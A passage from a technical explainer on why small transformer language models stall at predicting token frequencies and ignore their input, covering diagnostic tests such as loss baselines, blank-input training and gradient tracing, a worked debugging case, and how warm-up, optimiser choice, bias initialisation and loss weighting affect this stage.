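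*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a related result for a small transformer that has to detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol, and has to learn from examples which symbol that is. Its output is an attention-weighted average of one number per symbol, minus a constant. If all these numbers are equal, changing the attention weights doesn't change the average, so the gradient on attention is zero.

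Taking one gradient step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, and then training the output weights further can provably bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Taking the attention step first fails for at least one possible symbol. In experiments with 50 symbols, training attention first gave 76% accuracy on average, and training the output weights first gave 100%. The order mattered less when the model had four attention heads and had to detect two symbols together, possibly because the random starting weights already gave some heads a useful signal.

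The plateau persisted in Gopalani and Hu's experiments even when the MLP was already trained. This is compatible with these theories because, although a trained MLP might have given attention a useful output layer from the start, the weights that determine what information the attention layer passes on were still untrained. In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, supplying the right output weights only shortens the plateau, because attention to the right vector still has to grow from $1/T$. The plateau disappears if the right attention is supplied instead, because the output weights then improve steadily from the first step.

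A model with several attention heads can go through a series of partial solutions. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained three-head models on sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions of differing importance. By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. At each stage, the model's predictions resembled those of a model that could see only the groups learned so far. A simplified model whose heads started out identical learned only the first pattern.

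In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated Gopalani and Hu's intervention on a task with much longer sequences. The model has to predict a row of cells from the previous row, and each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in that previous row. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

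Baherwani and colleagues also tested Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on simple skills such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. Models that learned a skill did so suddenly, but the timing differed between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint where a skill first appeared into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model's other weights could evidently already use these patterns, as Zucchet and colleagues' theory would predict. But Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result shows only that better attention was enough to produce the skill there. Other parts of the model may also have improved.

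## How to tell that a model is ignoring its input

A small transformer on a training plateau may output the same repeated number as one with a bug in its training code, even though the first will soon learn its task and the second never will. To tell them apart, developers have to check whether the model's probabilities depend on its input and, if they don't, find out why.

Faulty training code often runs without an error message. Karpathy (2019) warns in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that most mistakes leave a network that still trains but works somewhat worse. Four of the tests below come from this blog post: checking the starting loss, training on blank input, fitting one tiny batch, and using gradients to trace which inputs affect which outputs. It makes sense to first use measurements on the existing run to check whether the model ignores its input, and then run short experiments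 to help find the cause.

### Check the loss before training

Before the first update, the average loss should be close to $\ln V$, or about 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary. A much higher value usually means the initial logits are too spread out. If they are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is about $\ln V + \sigma^2/2$. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 11.3 nats when $\sigma$ is 1 and 12.8 when it is 2.

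This check can reveal a bad starting point, but a model that will later ignore its input also starts near $\ln V$. If developers set the output biases to match the token frequencies before training, as Karpathy recommends for unbalanced data, the loss should instead start near the unigram entropy.

An untrained model's top choice is a poor guide to whether it is ignoring its input. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) shows that an untrained network can put nearly every input in the same class, even without bias terms. In one example, small untrained networks sorted photographs of dogs and cats. They usually put almost all the photographs in a single class when built with one common choice of components, and usually split them about evenly when built with another.

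An untrained network can pick the same class for nearly every photograph without ignoring its input. Random weights give each class's score its own average, and if these averages differ by more than the scores vary between photographs, the same class nearly always wins, even though the scores still depend on the photograph. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes the effect by comparing the same two quantities.

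Training has to remove this bias before the network can do well on balanced data. With two equally common classes, a network that puts 90% of examples in one class can classify at most 60% of them correctly. Francazi and colleagues found that a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear. Their experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how long it would last in a language model.

### Compare the loss with token counts

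Developers can calculate the unigram entropy of their own data by counting the targets. They can also count pairs of neighbouring tokens and calculate the bigram entropy, the lowest loss a model can reach using only the latest token:

$$H_2 = -\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln p(b \mid a)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of pairs in which token $b$ follows token $a$. In a healthy run on ordinary text, the loss falls below the unigram entropy and later below the bigram entropy. If the model makes the same prediction for every input, the loss levels off at or above the unigram entropy. A loss between the two entropies means the model is using some information from its input, but perhaps only the latest token or its position.

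The counts must cover the same targets as the loss. Suppose half the targets were padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length, and the other half followed the umbrella stall's overall shares. The unigram entropy would be 1.333 nats. A model that knew where the padding was and predicted the overall shares everywhere else would have a loss of 0.640 nats, which would look excellent even though the model had learned nothing about sales beyond those shares.

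Bigram counts from a small text give an entropy that is too low, because many tokens appear only once and the counts make whatever followed them look certain. It is safer to estimate the pair probabilities on the training text, leaving some probability for pairs that never appeared, and then measure the loss of those estimates on held-out text.

A model can use its input and still have a loss near the unigram entropy. Suppose a model of the stall gives the right probabilities on wet days, but on dry days gives "0" a probability of 97% and each other figure 1%. Its overconfidence on dry days raises its average loss to 1.286 nats, almost the same as the best constant answer's 1.280, even though its predictions depend on the weather.

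A very low loss can also indicate a fault, as with the shifted targets in suhlee's code. Karpathy lists a similar one, in which the model receives the token it is supposed to predict.

Some tasks include unpredictable tokens. In their moving-window puzzle, Gopalani and Hu trained the model on the whole sequence, including the random input numbers. Fifteen of the 32 tokens it predicts are therefore random, and the lowest possible loss on each is $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats, so even a perfect model has an average loss of about 1.30 nats. Developers should look at the loss on the answers alone to judge whether a model uses its input.

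### Compare the outputs with one another

The most direct test is to give the model a few hundred different prompts and record its full probabilities for each. Let $q_i$ be the probabilities for prompt $i$, $\bar q$ their average, and $p$ the unigram distribution. With $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D(q_i \,\Vert\, p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D(q_i \,\Vert\, \bar q) + D(\bar q \,\Vert\, p)$$

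The left side is the average divergence of the outputs from the token frequencies. It equals the divergence of the outputs from their own average, which measures how much they change across inputs, plus the divergence of that average from the token frequencies. For three models of the stall, the values in nats are:

| Model | Divergence from token frequencies | Change across inputs | Divergence of the average output |
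|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each figure 25% | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Always gives the overall shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the right shares for the weather | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |

A model that guesses uniformly and one that uses the weather perfectly both diverge from the token frequencies, so measuring that divergence alone can't tell them apart. They differ in how much their predictions change across inputs. This change is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and it rises in a healthy training run as the model begins to use context.

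The prompts should be the same length and share their last few tokens. Otherwise, a model that uses only position or the latest token will appear to use context. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, must also be disabled because it makes the outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same.

It also helps to repeat the measurement during training. The forum post *Transformer model prediction same every time* describes a model that filled in a missing word with "the" for every input after two passes through the data, and with "we" for every input after ten. A model that had settled on the token frequencies would keep predicting the most common token. Here, several words may have been nearly tied, or the output may still have been shifting with the latest batches.

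The full probabilities would help show which of these happened. Karpathy recommends watching predictions on one fixed test batch throughout training, partly because a learning rate that is too high or too low changes how much those predictions fluctuate.

For long pieces of generated text, comparing one token's probabilities at a time isn't enough. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, developed a test for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. They take $P$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, then calculate how probable the model finds each response under every prompt in the batch. The score is how often a response is most probable under its own prompt:

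$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,i = \arg\max_j \ln p(z_{i,k}\mid x_j)\Big]$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th response to prompt $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 when the match is correct and 0 otherwise. If the responses are unrelated to their prompts, the accuracy is about $1/P$, or 1.56% with 64 prompts.

Many developers instead monitor entropy, which measures how varied the responses to one prompt are and can be high even when those responses are unrelated to the prompt. At the stall, the best constant answer has an entropy of 1.280 nats, higher than the informed model's average of 1.054.

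Wang and colleagues found that entropy had a slightly negative correlation with final performance, between −0.11 and −0.14, while one of their measures of input dependence had a moderate correlation of only +0.39. A high matching score doesn't show that a response is good, because a response that merely copied distinctive words from its prompt would be easy to match to that prompt.

### Train on blank or mismatched inputs

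Karpathy suggests checking whether a model learns anything from its input by training a second model with all the inputs set to zero. The model trained on real inputs should do better. For a language model, the equivalent is to replace every input token with the same token and leave the targets unchanged. In the stall example, the loss would settle at 1.280 nats with blank input and 1.054 nats with the weather as input.

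Another version of the test pairs each input with the targets of a different example. This keeps the inputs realistic and preserves the token frequencies, but breaks the link between input and target. If a model does equally well on real and mismatched pairs, it has learned nothing useful from that link.

Both comparisons need enough training time. A healthy model can match its blank-input counterpart at first because it is still learning the token frequencies. In Pythia, this would have been true for roughly the first 256 steps, so comparing two runs at step 100 could make a normal model look broken.

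A large network can memorise mismatched input-target pairs if it sees them repeatedly, which makes its training loss misleadingly low. Reshuffling the pairs on every pass or comparing losses on held-out text avoids this. A model trained on blank inputs can learn which tokens are common at each position, so its loss may be a little below the unigram entropy.

### Fit one tiny batch

If the model seems to ignore its input, the next step is to check whether it can learn at all. Karpathy recommends training on a single batch of as few as two examples until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. The predictions should then match the labels exactly. If they don't, there is a bug that needs fixing before a larger run.

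Universities still teach a version of this test. In spring 2026, *Homework #1* for a University of Washington machine learning course asked students to train a one-layer transformer on the string "I love machine learning". The loss should go to zero, and the model should then reproduce the string exactly. Generating the text also tests the code that turns probabilities into words.

A single string is a weak test of whether a model uses its input. The model could learn that "love" belongs in one position and "machine" in the next without using any of the input words. Two strings of the same length prevent this, because the model has to tell them apart.

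With two strings, the lowest possible loss may be above zero. If both begin with the same start marker but have different first words, the marker doesn't determine which word comes next. The model's lowest possible loss at that position is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, which it reaches by giving each word a probability of one half. Averaged over four predictions per string, the lowest loss is 0.17 nats.

A model that passes this test can store the examples in its weights, but it may still fail to learn from a large text. With two memorised sentences, it needs only one word that differs between them to recite the right one. Two examples are also unlikely to expose faults that depend on padding or unusual lengths, so a second test on a larger sample is useful.

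### Trace which inputs affect which outputs

Gradients can show whether an output depends on an input. Karpathy suggests replacing the loss with the sum of one example's outputs and calculating that sum's gradient with respect to every input in the batch. Only that example's inputs should have nonzero gradients.

This check catches a common mistake, reshaping an array incorrectly, which mixes data between examples in a batch. According to Karpathy, a network with this mistake will typically still train fairly well because it learns to ignore data from the other examples.

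The same method works for positions within a text. Tokens are whole numbers and have no gradient, so developers calculate the gradient for the vectors that represent them. The logits at the fifth position should depend only on the first five input tokens. A nonzero gradient for a later token means that the prediction depends on text the model is supposed to predict. If the gradient is exactly zero for all of the first four tokens, attention isn't carrying any information from those positions.

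This test should use logits. Probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero whatever the model does. Output weights that start at exactly zero also block the gradient, even when the rest of the network is correct.

A nonzero gradient shows only that a path from input to output exists. If a model gives nearly the same answer for every input, its gradients may be tiny but not zero, because training has not yet made that path useful. An exact zero suggests a problem in the code or the starting weights, while a very small value more likely reflects what the model has learned so far.

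### Treat repetition and similarity as warning signs

Repetition frequency and cosine similarity are easy to measure, but high values don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, since Gopalani and Hu saw both rise early in runs where the model later solved its puzzles. Each measure is also computed only within a single sequence.

Developers can test whether a model depends on its input by comparing its hidden states for different inputs at the same position. Subtracting the average hidden state first makes small but useful differences easier to see. In the earlier example, the hidden states were (1, 0.1) on dry days and (1, −0.1) on wet days, so subtracting the average leaves vectors that point in opposite directions.

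In Gopalani and Hu's small models, the hidden states collapsed only after training started. They contrast this with earlier work on deep transformers, where the hidden states can collapse at initialisation. High similarity between hidden states before the first update therefore suggests a problem with the design or the starting weights, while a later rise may be temporary.

### A model stuck at 10%

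A post on the PyTorch forum, *nn.TransformerEncoder-based language model always generates the most common token*, illustrates these tests. Within a few dozen batches, the model's accuracy levelled off at about 10% and its loss stopped changing. The model predicted the most common token whatever the input. That token made up about 10% of the training data, so always predicting it would give the same accuracy. The results were similar when the poster shuffled the data into nonsense.

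The poster had already trained a good model on the same data with another library, Trax, so the data did contain something to learn. Different learning rates, a warm-up period and new starting weights made no difference. Both facts point to a fault in the new code. The post doesn't identify one, so the explanation that follows is inferred from the code and unconfirmed.

The model receives a table in which each row is a position and each column is an example. The code flattens the outputs row by row, so the list contains the first prediction for every example, then the second for every example, and so on. The list of targets appears to be grouped by example instead. The loss function compares the two lists entry by entry, and the program reports no error because they have the same length.

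A batch of two examples with three positions each shows the effect. The inputs are "the cat sat" and "we like red", and the correct next words are "cat sat down" and "like red wine".

| Place in the list | What the model has read | Correct next word | Target the loss uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | cat | cat |
| 2 | we | like | sat |
| 3 | the cat | sat | down |
| 4 | we like | red | like |
| 5 | the cat sat | down | red |
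| 6 | we like red | wine | wine |

Only the first and last predictions have the right target. In a batch of 32 examples with 50 positions each, the same mistake would leave two correct pairs out of 1,600. Most of the others would pair a prediction for one sentence with a word from another. The model could then do little better than learn the token frequencies. Shuffling the data would hardly matter, because the code would already have separated the inputs from their targets.

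The numbers in the post fit this explanation. The four sentences in its sample all begin with token 1 followed by token 2, and the poster was surprised that the model couldn't learn even this opening. But the list of targets starts with 2, 3, 115 and 5, which are consecutive tokens from the first sentence. If those four sentences made up the whole batch, the code would compare four identical predictions with four different targets, when the correct target was 2 every time.

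Some of the usual tests would miss this fault. With only one example in the batch, the two orders are the same, so the code would pass the University of Washington's single-string test. With the two sentences in the table, the model could still reduce the loss to zero by memorising the wrong pairs. It would then continue "we" with "sat", so developers should check the generated text as well as the loss.

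Tracing gradients from the model's outputs would also miss the fault, because it occurs after the model makes its predictions. The trace has to start from a single term in the loss. For the second entry in the table, the target "sat" comes from the first sentence, but the gradient would lead to "we" in the second sentence.

Karpathy advises decoding the data into readable form immediately before they enter the network. In this case, developers would also need to decode the data at the loss and print each context next to its target. Another quick check would be to train with a batch size of one. If the model then began to learn, the order of the lists would be the likely cause.

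### Scores that miss the failure

A model that ignores context can do very well on some language tests. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests. Each test has 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair has one correct sentence and one with a mistake. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

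A unigram model got every pair right on seven grammatical phenomena, 98.1% right on another, and every pair wrong on eight others. In one BLiMP test, a model can get a perfect score by always preferring words such as "she" and "he" to "herself" and "himself". Because "she" and "he" are much more common, a model could make this choice from frequency alone.

Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so a score of 0% is as informative as 100%. A 0% score means the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence, perhaps because the mistake uses a more common word. An average over many tests can hide both extremes. Reporting the unigram model's score next to the language model's on each test shows them.

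A model that repeats a single word may still be using its input. At the stage when models often do this, the small version of GPT-2 that Choshen and colleagues trained failed on only four of the eight phenomena that the unigram model got completely wrong. Its most likely next word may have depended mainly on frequency, even though its choice between two similar sentences already depended partly on context.

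Scores based on shared wording have a similar weakness. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that write reports on three-dimensional CT scans of the chest. The systems gave many scans nearly the same report, which listed few findings. One system, SAMF, had the highest score for word overlap with the radiologists' reports, 0.388. But it scored only 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false findings, and it detected none of the rarest findings.

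Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also built their own system, which identifies the findings before it writes the report. Its word overlap was lower, at 0.298, but it scored 0.486 on the findings. A standard report shares much of its wording with most real reports, so it can score well without describing the patient. The SAMF reports did depend on the scan to some extent, but they show how a text can score well on the parts that depend least on the input.

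Sometimes a model works properly but its printed text is wrong. The Kempner Institute's *Debug training regressions*, a guide to its training software, describes runs that have a sensible loss but produce nonsense. This happens because the vocabulary size changed or the run used the wrong tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. A simple way to rule this out is to decode a known passage and check that it comes back unchanged.

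### Find the cause

Once the tests show that a model ignores its input, comparing it with one that works can narrow down the reason. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends starting from a proven model and training set-up, and never changing anything without testing that it helps. If developers add changes one at a time, they know which change to examine when a run fails.

Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens before a fault led it to restart the training. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), several processors that shared the work of each layer had started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. The model was learning, but less well than expected. Tests for a constant answer wouldn't catch such a fault, but a comparison with an earlier model might.

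Without a working model to compare with, developers can add a simple pattern to the data, such as a rule that every tenth token repeats the one before it. If the model learns this rule but nothing else, the code probably works, and the original inputs may contain little information about the targets. If it can't learn even the rule, the code or the training settings are more likely at fault.

If language models can't avoid the word-frequency stage, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest, a run whose loss is at the unigram entropy is worrying only if it stays there much longer than similar runs did.

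| Cause | Loss | Real inputs against blank ones | Tiny batch | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal early stage | Nears the unigram entropy, then keeps falling | Same at first, then real inputs do better | Fits and generates the right text | Outputs start to differ across inputs, at about the same point as in similar healthy runs |
| Data or code fault | Stays near the unigram entropy, or is far too low | Usually little or no difference | Doesn't fit, or fits and generates the wrong text | Printed pairs are wrong, or gradients lead to the wrong inputs |
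| Optimisation fault | Hardly moves, jumps around, or stays near the unigram entropy | Little difference at these settings | May fit only at another learning rate | The same code and data work with different settings |
| Inputs carry no information | On held-out text, never falls below the unigram entropy | No difference on held-out text | Can fit by memorising | The same code learns an added pattern, but no method beats the token frequencies on the original data |

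## What keeps a model at the constant answer, and what moves it on

A model's loss can stay near the unigram entropy even when the data and code are sound and the targets line up with the inputs. The model may be slow to learn which inputs to attend to, as in Gopalani and Hu's puzzles. Training may have started with steps that were too large, or the optimiser may handle rare tokens badly. Some remedies only change how quickly a model reaches the lowest loss, while others change the loss itself and therefore the probabilities the model learns to give.

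### Large early steps

In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 5,000 steps, with and without warm-up. At the same peak learning rate, the run without warm-up progressed faster at first, but a run that warmed up over the first 5% of training soon overtook it and stayed ahead for the rest of training.

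Liu noticed that the loss curve of the run without warm-up flattened slightly around 7.5, close to the 7.57 that Zipf's law gives for the unigram entropy. Liu hypothesizes that large early steps let a model learn token frequencies quickly but are too coarse for it to learn how tokens depend on one another. The model would then move towards a saddle at the unigram distribution and take longer to leave.

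Liu presents this only as a hypothesis, and the toy model behind it can't test the main claim. In that model the next token is independent of the current one, so the unigram distribution is the best possible answer and there is nothing better to learn. The match between 7.5 and 7.57 could also be a coincidence, since any successful run passes through 7.5 on its way down. Researchers could check by measuring how much the model's probabilities change across prompts during the slow stretch, or by training on text with a different unigram entropy to see whether the slow stretch moves with it.

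Kosson and colleagues found several reasons why early steps are too large. AdamW's correction for momentum (its running average of past gradients) inflates the first updates, and those updates are large compared with the starting weights. The gradients from different examples also point in similar directions at first, so a single step changes the hidden states for all of them. This fits Liu's account, because gradients that all move the model towards the token frequencies would be similar.

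The lasting damage may instead come from dead neurons, which output zero for every input and stop learning. Liu mentions this alternative, and in a small image network the damage correlated with the number of dead neurons. When Kosson and colleagues limited each update relative to the size of the weights and raised the momentum, the language model did best with no warm-up. They still recommend a short warm-up in practice.

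A newer explanation doesn't involve token frequencies. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, cut warm-up to 16 steps for models with 93 and 170 million parameters. At every learning rate they tried, the loss flattened near the end of warm-up, and higher rates produced higher spikes. They attribute this to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. For a single weight at distance $x$ from its best value, with sharpness $\lambda$,

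$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2, \qquad x \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

If $\lambda$ is 100, a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. A rate of 0.019 overshoots and removes only 19% of the loss per step. At 0.021, the loss grows by 21% per step. Sharpness jumps after the first update and then falls quickly, so a rate that stalls training at step 16 can be safe later.

Both explanations could be right, since a model that has just learned the token frequencies could also be in a sharp region. But sharpness alone doesn't explain why the loss would plateau at the unigram entropy in particular.

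Either way, the remedy is a longer warm-up or a lower peak rate. Zhou and colleagues found that the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak rate over most of the range they tested, but not at the highest rate. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warming up for 1% to 5% of training left runs unstable, while 10% gave noticeably smoother results. A longer warm-up probably doesn't remove the word-frequency stage, because the stage also appeared in the Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues trained with a very long warm-up.

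### Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser

Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) counted 10 billion tokens of educational web text and found that 30 different tokens made up a third of it, another 1,215 made up the next third, and 49,059 made up the last third.

Plain gradient descent learns these rare tokens slowly. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) explain why with a simplified model in which each token $k$ has its own weight. If the token's share of the text is $\pi_k$, the weight's distance from its best value after $t$ steps is

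$$w_k(t) = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0)$$

The learning rate can't go much above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the share of the most common token, without making that token's weight unstable. At this rate, the weight for a token 1,000 times rarer covers 0.1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 690 steps to get halfway. Sign descent avoids this slowdown because it uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each gradient by its recent size.

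Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and split the text into tenths by token frequency. Adam lowered the loss on every tenth. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarer ones, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training.

We would expect that from a model that had learned little more than frequencies for those tokens. With Liu's Zipf frequencies, the rarest tenth of the text has an average loss of about 12.7 nats under the unigram distribution, compared with 10.8 under uniform guessing. But Kunstner and colleagues didn't compare the model's output with the unigram distribution, and the model could have been using context well for common tokens.

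They also produced the same problem in images. They added 10,240 new classes with five examples each to the ten MNIST digit classes, which had about 5,000 examples each. They made the new classes by putting a small barcode in the corner of existing images. Gradient descent almost stopped improving on the rare half of the data. When the network trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes were equally common, it reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes themselves were not too hard to learn.

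Unequal frequencies alone don't cause the delay in learning rare classes. When the inputs had almost nothing in common, gradient descent learned rare classes without the delay, at a rate that didn't depend on class frequency. The component that inputs share helps a network learn the constant answer, but it also seems to slow its learning of rare classes.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how the delay grows with vocabulary size in a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it, with squared error and Zipf frequencies. The number of steps needed to remove 90% of the avoidable loss grows as the vocabulary size to the power 0.9 for gradient descent, and as its square root for sign descent. Doubling the vocabulary therefore requires about 87% more steps with gradient descent and 41% more with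 sign descent. The predictions roughly matched results on real web text.

A later test complicates the claim that token frequencies explain Adam's advantage. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reports training runs of 160-million-parameter models on 1.3 billion tokens at several batch sizes. With 1,024 sequences per batch, gradient descent with momentum did worse than Adam on all tokens, especially rare ones. With 64 per batch, it nearly matched Adam, although the mix of rare and common tokens was the same. In longer runs with very small batches, it beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

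The number of steps may explain why these results differ. On the same amount of text, the smaller batch allows about 40,000 steps and the larger one about 2,500. Srećković and colleagues found that gradient descent improved greatly with more steps, even at larger batch sizes, and Kunstner and colleagues saw it eventually learn every class in a small linear model. So skewed frequencies seem to slow gradient descent rather than stop it, which matters most when large batches allow few steps.

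Muon, a newer optimiser, goes further than Adam by giving weak patterns in the data steps as large as strong ones. It does this by splitting the gradient for a whole table of weights into modes and giving each mode the same strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps on a 160-million-parameter model. On a separate test of factual knowledge, both did well on common items and Muon did better on rare ones. Muon can also make predictions of common tokens worse, at least early in training. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026), a small GPT-2 trained with Muon had a lower loss on rare tokens by step 2,000 than a fully trained reference model, but its loss on common tokens got worse.

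Adam has a cost too. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that it can settle on probabilities that are too low. A rare token's logit gets a large push up when the token appears and small pushes down at every other step. Adam divides each push by the recent size of the gradient, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the push up more than the later pushes down. For a simplified Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals, the final probability is the true frequency multiplied by approximately

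$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which Adam averages. If Adam averages over 20 steps, a token that appears once every 100 steps has $\kappa = 5$, and its predicted probability ends up at about 22% of its true frequency. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help. When tokens appeared at random intervals, the error for rare tokens was even larger.

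Plain gradient descent settles at the true frequency, so Adam can learn rare tokens sooner and still end up less accurate on them. The size of the error depends on how many tokens are in a batch. With the same averaging, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about 1 in 82,000 if a batch has 4,096 tokens, but only for tokens rarer than 1 in 40 million if a batch has two million tokens, as in Pythia. Kar found that, in a small language model trained on data with known probabilities, the optimisers with this bias fitted those probabilities less well.

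### Starting with the token frequencies

Developers can also give a model the token frequencies before training begins. If $h$ is the last hidden state, $W$ the output weights and $b$ the output bias, the model's probabilities are

$$q \;\propto\; e^{Wh}\cdot e^{b}$$

The factor $e^{Wh}$ depends on context, while $e^{b}$ is the same everywhere. Setting $b_i = \ln p_i$ makes $e^{b}$ the unigram distribution, so the rest of the network only has to learn how context changes it. On a dry day at the umbrella stall, $e^{Wh}$ would multiply the share of "0" by 1.75, divide that of "1" by three, halve that of "2" and leave that of "5" unchanged.

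Meister and colleagues tested this on translation between English and German, Afrikaans or Rundi. They compared it with starting the bias at zero and with having no bias, with five random seeds per setting. The final translations were as good or better on five of the six datasets. Average translation quality over the first 20,000 updates, measured with BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations), was also higher on five of the six.

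A constant answer can't translate a sentence, so higher early scores mean that the models were using the source text sooner. That could just be a head start. If a model skipped 500 updates of learning frequencies and then learned at the usual speed, its average score over 20,000 updates would rise by about 2.5% of its score at the end of them. A better final result is harder to explain as a head start, because the models trained until they stopped improving. Meister and colleagues suggest that the network may have had more capacity left for other patterns, or that a different start may have changed the course of training.

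In another test, the benefit was limited to early training. In *Initializing the Bias in Output Layers*, cmpatino trained an image classifier to tell frogs from everything else, with one frog in every ten pictures. Setting the output bias to match these class frequencies lowers the expected starting loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and in the test it removed the steep first drop in loss. With a network already trained on other images, both starts performed equally well by the fifth pass through the data. With an untrained network, the standard start was ahead by then, and the two were similar once training had converged. This was a small experiment with two classes, so it is weak evidence about a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

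The bias hardly moved in the translation models, whatever its starting value. A model whose bias started at zero therefore stored the token frequencies in its other weights, even though the bias could have held them. Adam may explain this, because its first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, and each logit depends on one bias but hundreds of output weights. If 500 numbers in the hidden state have a shared component averaging 0.5 in size, that step can shift a logit 250 times as far through the weights as through the bias.

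Meister and colleagues also tried keeping models away from the unigram distribution early in training, by rewarding them for diverging from it. The final models were no better, and some were worse. This is evidence against treating the word-frequency stage as harmful in itself, but the reward was also a poor one. For a true distribution $p(i \mid c)$ in context $c$ and a reward of strength $\lambda$, the part of the loss that depends on the model's probabilities is

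$$-\sum_i \big(p(i\mid c)-\lambda\,p_i\big)\ln q_i$$

If a token's true probability in some context is below $\lambda$ times its overall frequency, the model can lower this loss without limit by pushing the token's probability towards zero. In ordinary text, many tokens are very unlikely in most contexts, so the method could work only briefly, early in training.

### Changing the loss

Another way to help rare tokens is to give them more weight in the loss. Kunstner and colleagues trained with gradient descent and multiplied each token's loss by either $1/\pi_k$ or $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$. Weighting by $1/\pi_k$ did not help on some problems, but weighting by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ consistently did better than no weighting, even on the ordinary loss.

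Weighting changes the probabilities that minimise the loss. If token $i$ has weight $w_i$, the best prediction in context $c$ is

$$q_i \;\propto\; w_i\,p(i\mid c)$$

At the stall, the ordinary loss of a model that perfectly minimises each weighted loss would be:

| Weight | Best constant answer for 0, 1, 2 and 5 | Its ordinary loss | Ordinary loss using the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.280 | 1.054 |
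| $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ | 33%, 28%, 23%, 16% | 1.304 | 1.077 |
| $1/\pi_k$ | 25% each | 1.386 | 1.155 |

With the strongest weighting, uniform guessing becomes the best constant answer. The model then gains nothing from learning token frequencies, but it still has to learn to use the context. In principle, dividing each probability by its token's weight and rescaling recovers the true probabilities, and with them the lost accuracy. In practice, the correction would be only as good as the model's fit to the weighted loss.

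Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed, targets repetition instead. It adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context, unless the token is the correct next one. They reported that it made generated text less repetitive. Suppose only one earlier token is a candidate, with a true probability $r$ of coming next. With a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the best probability to give it is

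$$q = \frac{r}{r+(1+\alpha)(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is 30% and $\alpha$ is 1, the best answer is about 18%. Even a perfect learner would then underestimate the chance of a repeat, adding 0.045 nats to the expected log loss for that prediction. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a program that generates text.

A model could also avoid the penalty without understanding its input, by lowering the probability of every token it has just seen and rotating through the most common words. Greedy decoding would no longer print "the the the", but the text would be no more related to the prompt.

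### Returning to the constant answer on unfamiliar inputs

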